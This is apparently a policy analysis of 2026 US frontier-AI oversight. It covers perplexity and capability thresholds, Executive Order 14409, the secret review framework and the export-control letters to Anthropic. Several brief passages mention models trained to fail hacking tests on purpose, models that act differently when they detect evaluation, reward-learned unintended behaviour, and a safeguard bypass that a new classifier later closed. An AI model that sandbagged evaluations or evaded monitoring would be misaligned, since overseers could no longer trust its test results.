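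Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because it improves whether a developer buys more chips or finds a better algorithm. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a commenter from METR, a research group that tests AI models, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for slowing AI development but thought it was much better than compute alone.

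A perplexity limit could still quickly become outdated and need replacing. OpenAI published results for 13 models on text from its own codebase, and Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Developers would have needed about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, at the earlier pace, but would need less than seven weeks at the later one.

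Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his examples. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was the stronger model. These are Anthropic's own scores for a competitor's products, but any measure taken before reinforcement learning would miss the capability it adds.

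His second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as good. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan considers that more dangerous, because a model can learn from rewards to behave in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

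Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their perplexity per token is lower and they would look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring perplexity per character would fix that. Finding a common test text is harder, because every developer would have to run its models on the text without training on it. OpenAI's private code, for example, is unsuitable for testing Anthropic's models. A government laboratory such as CAISI could hold a secret text and run the tests itself, but it would need access to models early, before reinforcement learning.

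Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for some of this criticism. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two require testing the finished model.

### Tested capability

Under a capability threshold, a rule applies to a model once the model can do something specified in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Researchers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers publish safety frameworks in which they name, before testing, the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards.

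Trump's June 2026 order sets a classified threshold for cyber capabilities and calls the models above it "covered frontier models". In a system like this, officials write a set of secret tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. They test each model on the tasks and compare its score with the threshold they have chosen. If the threshold turns out too high or too low, they can change it without publishing anything.

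Setting the threshold by a capability score solves the main problem with setting it by compute, since the rule covers any model that reaches the score, however little compute its developer used. Officials can also adjust the score in response to changes outside the model. If hospitals and power companies used AI to repair most of their software, for example, the same skill at hacking would do less harm, and officials could reasonably raise the threshold. They could lower it again if attackers found a new way to combine weaker models.

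However, these tests become less useful as models improve. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks "saturate" within months or years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model is above the threshold, but not by how much, so officials who want a higher threshold have to write harder tasks first. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported that models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

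Officials have good reason to keep a cyber benchmark secret, because developers could train for published tasks and attackers might get ideas from them. But secrecy makes it hard for companies to plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. A developer can ask the government about a model it is still building, but the answer covers only that model and doesn't reveal the threshold for the next one. Outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same threshold to every company. Foreign developers may also get into trouble with their own governments for handing a model to a US intelligence agency.

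A capability test also covers only the dangers that its designers thought of. The June 2026 benchmark, for instance, measures only cyber skills. Officials could add tests for biological weapons, but the simulation with novices needs human participants and probably months of work. A compute threshold is crude, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which dangers a model will pose.

Finally, a capable model can get a low score. Ho and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the instructions, software tools and computing time that testers give a model. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could submit a version with weak tools, or train the model to fail tasks that look like hacking tests. Models may also fail such tests without anyone intending it. Pachocki expects them to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, which makes a poor result harder to trust.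 The government can reduce these problems by testing the final version with the best available tools, but it needs skilled staff and enough time with the model.

### Level or step?

A more basic disagreement is about whether the threshold should be a level of capability or a jump in capability. David Sacks, a technology investor and one of Trump's advisers on AI, wrote that everyone in his discussions had agreed that the June order should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". He gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example and excluded "incremental version numbers of existing models", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. But the order directs officials to set a threshold using the benchmark, and doesn't mention a step-change.

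Sacks's reading makes some practical sense because developers release small updates often, and a government with few expert testers would waste their time by examining every one. A minor update to a model that is already covered probably poses few new risks.

But a rule that covers only large jumps can miss large gains made through small updates. Suppose the benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and a developer's successive models score 40, 52, 64, 76 and 88. A fixed threshold of 60 would cover the third model and all later ones. A rule that requires a jump of at least 15 points over the previous model would cover none of them, although the last scores more than twice as high as the first. A company could deliberately keep each jump below 15 points, because it decides how often to publish a new version and what to call it. Comparing each new model with the last one the government tested, whatever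 its name, would remove most of this problem.

"Step-change" is also hard to define. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. A rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark may reflect a smaller real improvement than a rise from 90% to 95%, if the last few tasks are much harder than the rest. This objection applies less severely to fixed thresholds, because officials using them only have to decide that a particular score is dangerous, and not also that two differences in score mean the same thing.

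### Designation by an official

Because no test is complete, a rule can leave the final decision to an official. The official looks at test results but can also consider things a benchmark doesn't measure, such as a recent attack or a warning from the developer's staff. The June 2026 order combines a benchmark with a discretionary designation by the NSA director. Similarly, the AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

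Designation by an official goes out of date more slowly than any numerical threshold, because the official can apply current knowledge to each case. Its weaknesses come from the official's discretion. CyberScoop reports that the June order gives AI companies significant influence over which models are covered. The companies know their models best, but they also have a stake in whether those models are covered. Political pressure is another danger. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said he would watch for signs that the administration was using the testing partnerships to push companies into changing their products for partisan reasons. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, similarly warned against using the order to punish companies. Publishing the criteria and giving written reasons for decisions would help, but both are difficult when the benchmark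 is classified.

An official also can't designate a model without knowing it exists. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reported that Anthropic's December 2026 charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model was clearly stronger than the company's best public one. Under a voluntary system, the government learns about such models when the developer chooses to mention them, which may be long after staff have started using them.

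### The size or spending of the developer

The last trigger is based on the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The risks a large developer poses often come from how it runs its research and protects its systems, so it makes sense to regulate those practices directly. Such a rule can also cover unreleased models, because it applies to the company before anyone knows what its next model can do.

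Company size changes more slowly than the compute needed for a capability, and accountants already measure it, but drafters have to choose carefully which spending to count. A threshold based on the cost of a single training run would go out of date just as a compute threshold does. At the sixfold rate, a capability that cost $100 million to train in October 2023 would cost about $400,000 by December 2026, even if chips had not become any cheaper. Total annual spending on AI research is a better choice, because the leading companies tend to put what they save into building stronger models.

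Officials could also count the total compute that a company uses to improve its models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute. Deciding which work counts is the hard part. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their research to avoid it. They note that the simplest option is to count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety, but they would still rather count some harmless work than miss work that makes models stronger.

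A rule based on company size misses a small organisation that builds a dangerous model, and algorithmic progress makes that case more likely every year. Such a rule can also burden a large company whose AI work is ordinary. Drafters therefore often combine company size with another trigger. California's SB 53, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

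A rule that joins the two triggers with "and" places its heaviest duties only on developers that meet both, so it has the gaps of both triggers. This spares small companies, but the second trigger does nothing to correct the drift in the first. Joining the triggers with "or" would cover a large company with efficient training methods as well as a small one with an enormous model. It would also cover many more harmless cases, so the rule's duties would have to be light, such as telling the government that a model exists and letting officials decide whether to test it.

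## The narrow order of June 2026 and the details it left for later

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to work out in secret the trigger for reviewing powerful models and most of the other review arrangements. The order is also far smaller than Biden's 2023 order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks in Trump's order, whereas Stanford HAI found 150 requirements in Biden's. Stanford probably counted more finely, but that can't account for a gap this large. Six of the nine tasks concern cyber defence, such as protecting government networks and hiring specialists. Another requires the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting AI-assisted hacking. Only two deal with reviewing models before release.

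### Mythos and the options in May

Cybersecurity was not a high priority for the administration at first, and Trump significantly cut CISA's funding and staff, according to *Scoop*, Axios' May report on the draft order. Two new models changed officials' minds. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications on its own, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber caused similar alarm. Such models could let attackers break into hospitals and banks much faster, but they could also help those institutions fix the flaws first.

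Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to 50 organisations for that kind of repair work. When it wanted to add 70 more, the White House objected, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. So the government was already a customer for the most capable models while it was deciding how to oversee them.

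Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), drawing partly on New York Times reporting, described several kinds of oversight that officials were considering in early May. Under one plan, the Pentagon would have tested models before federal, state and local governments could use them. Under another, the government would have formally reviewed every new model before release. Some officials preferred a milder version that would give the government the first look at a model but no power to block it.

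Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went furthest in public, saying the White House was studying how future AI systems might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until the manufacturer shows it is safe and effective. A similar system for AI would be licensing, which a president probably couldn't impose without a statute. Other officials, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly played down the remark, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

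Officials also disagreed about which agency should do the testing. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, had just announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Within days, CAISI's staff had to take the announcement off the web, and nobody told them why. Others in the administration wanted the national security agencies to run the tests. One industry source complained to Axios that companies didn't want a process they had to "recreate on the fly every time there's new tech".

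### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying in. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American developers down and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

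A group in the administration, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted Trump to sign the order. Outside the government, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in the MAGA movement wanted much more, and had urged him days before the ceremony to make testing mandatory. In Congress, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer said the administration could use executive action to set up testing while legislators worked on a law.

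Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as an order on frontier models could be. They believed that stopping it had not freed companies from government involvement, because officials would keep asking for access to models informally, on terms that varied from case to case. They also expected a serious AI-enabled cyberattack eventually, and feared that a White House without an agreed process would overreact. Their first prediction came true within weeks, when officials intervened over the release of individual models. But Trump had already signed the order by then, and it did not prevent these interventions.

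He signed a revised version twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The leaked draft already contained the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, word for word, so that clause can't have been what satisfied the opponents. The most visible change was to the review window. Under the May draft, companies would have shared their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Companies reportedly wanted 14 days, and the final order has "up to 30".

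That was a bigger concession than the change in the numbers alone, because the draft set a minimum and the order sets a maximum. A developer that hands over a model five days before release still complies with the order. In another respect the concession was smaller, because the final window ends before the public release.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the rules on frontier models in only about 300 words. It gives the job to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with several White House officials and NIST.

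Under section 3(a), they have to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also have to set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean choosing the threshold, deciding that a particular model is above it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. It objects that if one official both sets and applies the standard, no outside expert can catch mistakes. It suggests having government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessment, with federal agencies still making the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but involving them would take extra time.

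The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the NSA-led review to work as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking that a civilian regulator would go through. The NSA also has an interest in using the models. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. This interest may make the NSA keen to examine models early but less willing to delay them.

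Under section 3(b), officials have to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

- ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure

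The order's 30 days come before a developer releases a model to its partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1. The government could have access from September 1, 61 days before the public. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partners' stage. A developer that gives its partners two months would therefore let the government see the model about as early as under the May draft, but one that gives them a week would not.

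Section 3(c) rules out reading "this section" as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The clause applies only to section 3, and the order's general provisions preserve every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department therefore kept its export controls, and the government applied them to two Anthropic models that same month. Under another standard provision, the order creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer couldn't sue them for breaking the order, though it could presumably withdraw from the voluntary arrangement.

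Section 3 also includes nothing about what should happen after the tests. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a power grid, the order wouldn't require the developer to fix anything or delay the release. The government would have to persuade the developer or use some other power.

### Officials' reasons for a narrow order

No official seems to have explained directly why Trump chose a narrow order over a comprehensive one like Biden's, but several explained why they wanted little regulation. In the order itself, Trump said that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". When he called off the signing in May, he told reporters that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of" the American lead over China and other countries. Hassett's remark about a giant bureaucracy reflects a similar concern. Sacks said on television that the "real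 issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese and other models would soon have advanced cyber skills too. He concluded that the government should "harden our systems", which is the subject of most of the order.

The speed of change is not the reason given in any of these explanations. Sacks expected rival models to catch up within about six months, but he used this as a reason to strengthen defences quickly. The order refers in passing to working with industry "as these capabilities evolve". In August, unnamed people familiar with a White House meeting told the Daily Signal that companies had received little guidance because the framework would change as the technology develops (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Their comment explains why the details were thin, but they may not have been officials.

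The pace of AI change is a reasonable argument for a narrow order, because a short text with one technical threshold is easier to keep current than 150 requirements. But the administration did not make that argument. Its stated reasons were competition with China and a dislike of regulation, which would apply just as much if AI were changing slowly.

### How a deadline postpones the hard choices

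In May, Trump's advisers disagreed about how much the government should do and who should do it. The order set a process and a deadline, which let him sign it before they had settled the details. The people who wanted a role for the government got one, and their opponents could still hope to limit it while the agencies worked out the rest.

The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It also doesn't make clear what resources the agencies will need, or who should do technical work such as building the benchmark. The order provides no new money. The Treasury, for instance, has to run a clearinghouse for software flaws but had not specifically requested funding for it in its 2027 budget. Staff were also short. Trump told the government to expand cyber hiring through its Tech Force programme, which had taken on only ten people since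 its launch in December, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Postponing the details has advantages when technology changes quickly. Officials who set a threshold in August can use evidence about models that did not exist in May. And because the threshold is outside the order, the NSA can change it without the president's signature.

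But companies kept releasing models during the 60 days, so the government was reviewing models before it had finished the rules for reviewing them. In late June, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, its executives told reporters that the voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The company had to agree on terms with officials while both sides were still working out what the usual terms should be. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that on June 24 the White House was also urging Meta to join the reviews that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined.

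A 60-day deadline also favours those who already have access to officials. Trump's officials didn't have to go through notice and comment, so they could choose whom to consult. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline. Their advice was probably useful, since they know the most about the models. But they also had the most to gain from a light review, or from one that smaller competitors would find difficult.

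### The August framework

On Monday, August 3, two days after the deadline, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The official would not describe its contents and did not mention the classified benchmark it depends on. The next day, officials went over the framework at the White House with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini's sources described the document as a current draft, and she could not tell whether it was final.

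Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day. The table compares their account, and some later details, with the order:

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Reported framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks |
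| Does it cover open models? | No mention | Excluded, but officials may add them |
| Who reviews a model? | The NSA director makes the determination | Officials from several agencies |
| When should a developer submit it? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| Who is a trusted partner? | Developers and the government choose together | Unclear, including for foreign governments |
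| What follows a bad result? | No mention | No details reported |

The framework seems to have made the answer to the first question less clear. The order has a definite test in principle, even if the threshold is secret. The people who spoke to Axios said the framework doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials may be relying on the classified benchmark for the definitions, but a company without access to it can't know that. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework.

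The exclusion of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, is a larger change. The order makes no exception for them. A practical argument for leaving them out is that the most worrying ones come from Chinese companies that wouldn't volunteer for an American intelligence review anyway. Officials were dealing with those separately, through decisions about access and government purchasing, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion also spares smaller American developers of open models the cost of a review.

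On safety grounds, though, the exclusion is hard to defend. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The time before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Officials seem to see the problem. Mitchell reported that they told companies at the August meeting that they might include open models later. Some open-model developers were unhappy with the exclusion because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

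Under the framework, the model also stays in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", as Axios put it. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the rule covers the danger of internal use, which release rules usually miss even though a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. It would also make the review much more burdensome. A company that relies on its best model for research would lose some of that use for up to a month, so it would have good reason to give the government fewer days.

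Asking for models that are almost ready for launch involves a similar trade-off. Testing a nearly finished model is more informative than testing an early version, because later training can add skills and safeguards. But if testers find a serious problem in the last week, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned launch. Because participation is voluntary, the developer could launch on schedule anyway.

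### Secrecy, and where the framework stands

The order requires a classified benchmark but doesn't classify the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House decided to share the framework's details only with companies in the process. An official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. According to Mitchell, the administration's defenders have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing.

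Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The distinction is persuasive, because an attacker would learn something from a list of hacking tests but very little from a rule about how long the government may keep a model. The argument for withholding the document because it keeps changing is even weaker, since agencies often publish drafts and number the revisions.

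Secrecy is a particular problem for a voluntary programme, because companies can't sensibly volunteer for terms they haven't seen. It also gives an advantage to the companies that have seen them. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that AI should be overseen by a civilian agency whose work people could see and question.

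Two proposals would make part of the system public without publishing the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review, while the hacking tests stay classified. A computing-power screen would need frequent updates, like any compute threshold, but mistakes would do little harm because the screen would only decide who gets tested. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This proposal seems easier, because the criteria would concern banks and utilities and reveal nothing about the models.

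The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. No public version appears to have come out by early December. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, has requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. He argues that the agencies involved can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential.

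There is no public list of models that have gone through the finished framework. The known cases came before it. The government worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, as Forlini reported. Companies have released several stronger models since August, and some may well have been reviewed. Outsiders also lost another source of information when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. So outsiders cannot tell from public evidence whether the framework has found any dangerous flaws, or whether the classified threshold has already needed changing.

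### How many reviews would run at once?

When the draft order still had a 90-day window, Chilson pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, as Frazier and Rozenshtein report. They wondered whether CAISI could review that many. His figure makes it possible to estimate how many reviews would overlap, using a standard result about queues:

reviews under way = models arriving per day × days per review

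Six models in 91 days is about 0.066 a day, or one every 15 days. With a 90-day window, about six reviews would be under way at any time, and with a 30-day window there would be two. Chilson's count may not be typical, so the table also shows the results if only a third of the models are covered, and if the release rate doubles:

| Review window | 2 models in three months | 6 models in three months | 12 models in three months |
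|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 30 days | 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 5.9 | 11.9 |

The table assumes that every developer takes part and uses the whole window. The true numbers are probably lower, because some companies will stay out or submit their models late, and many new models won't have dangerous cyber skills.

A shorter window doesn't reduce the workload of a small testing staff. Suppose the government has 30 testers and a new model arrives every 15 days. With a 90-day window, the testers have six models at a time, so each model gets five testers for 90 days, or 450 days of work. With a 30-day window, they have two models at a time, so each gets 15 testers for 30 days, which is also 450 days of work. The amount of testing per model depends on the number of testers and the release rate. If releases doubled and the staff stayed the same, each model would get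 half as much testing, whatever the window.

The extra 60 days would still have helped in other ways. Companies often release models close together to compete, and a longer window lets testers spread out the work when three arrive in the same week. Adding people also doesn't speed up some tasks. If testers find a flaw in widely used software, its maker needs time to write a fix and customers need time to install it.

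A longer review window can put a developer at a disadvantage because its rivals may release models in the meantime. At Chilson's rate, other companies would release about six models during a 90-day review and about two during a 30-day review. A 90-day delay would make many companies refuse a voluntary review, so the shorter window may give the government access to more models.

Ninety days is also long compared with the time between model versions. Anthropic's Fable 5 was on the market by June. Version 5.1 followed, and the company released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the versions came roughly two and a half months apart, a 90-day review of one would still have been running when the next was ready. A 30-day review would have finished by then. The order also doesn't say whether officials should review every upgrade.

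## Directives to single companies

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave officials until early August to write a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Anthropic released a new model seven days later, and OpenAI had one ready before the end of June. Officials dealt with each company separately, and both complied. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding letter under export-control law, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit its release to users the government had approved.

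### The letters to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that block many requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to repair their own software. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, together with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers.

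On Thursday evening Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around them, according to the keepingpacenews newsletter *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence. The department gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

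Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' public models could already do the same things.

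After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26 that let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the licence requirement. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked, although it was the version with the stronger safeguards, probably because anybody could sign up for it, while Mythos 5 was going to a list of organisations that officials could check one by one.

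The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic said blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, dedicated staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the tests. The June order had made such cooperation voluntary. Anthropic had already done some of it for nearly two years, but it offered to expand it while the department was deciding whether to lift a ban on its main product.

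### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick's June 12 letter was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department sends to a company in confidence. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor sales to Chinese buyers who might be involved in weapons programmes, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Many of the letters were early versions of broader public restrictions.

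Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Commerce Department's export regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

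Neither the letter nor its withdrawal went through public comment, because a letter applies regulations that already exist. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's work under that law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its notice-and-comment requirement.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress doubted that this shortcut was available for Fable 5. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they pointed out that section 4817 has its own process of public notice and consultation between agencies, and asked whether the department had followed it before treating the two models as an emerging technology. If the department skipped a required step, its first legal ground is weak.

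The second ground is also an awkward fit. The regulation concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, including, for example, a programmer in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using these provisions to impose a worldwide licence requirement on all foreign persons.

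### Is access to a model an export?

The letter is lawful only if Anthropic exports something when its model answers a foreign customer's question. Besides goods shipped abroad, export law covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which it treats as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Officials could therefore try to control a model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or access to the running model, and each requires a different legal argument.

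Weights are the easiest to treat as technology, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Fable 5's weights stay on servers Anthropic controls, and customers never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

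It is harder to tell whether a model's outputs count as controlled technology. The export regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but a summary of a contract would not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter named the two models and didn't mention particular outputs, so treating some outputs as controlled technology would not justify his order.

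The remaining possible basis is access itself, but the department's own past statements weigh against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In a 2016 rule, it said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

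The government's best argument probably rests on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. A foreign customer who asks enough questions may acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. The export regulations nonetheless exclude object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't seem to be enough to make something a deemed export.

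Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text makes the government's position look weaker, because Lutnick chose the broadest of the three targets, which also has the least support in the regulations.

The department has since made a general rule about remote access, but it covers only access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The licence requirement applies to the shipment of the chips, so the rule doesn't settle whether using a model remotely is an export. The rule also formally rescinds the Biden-era regulations that had put model weights on the control list. The department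 never enforced those regulations.

### What a court could do

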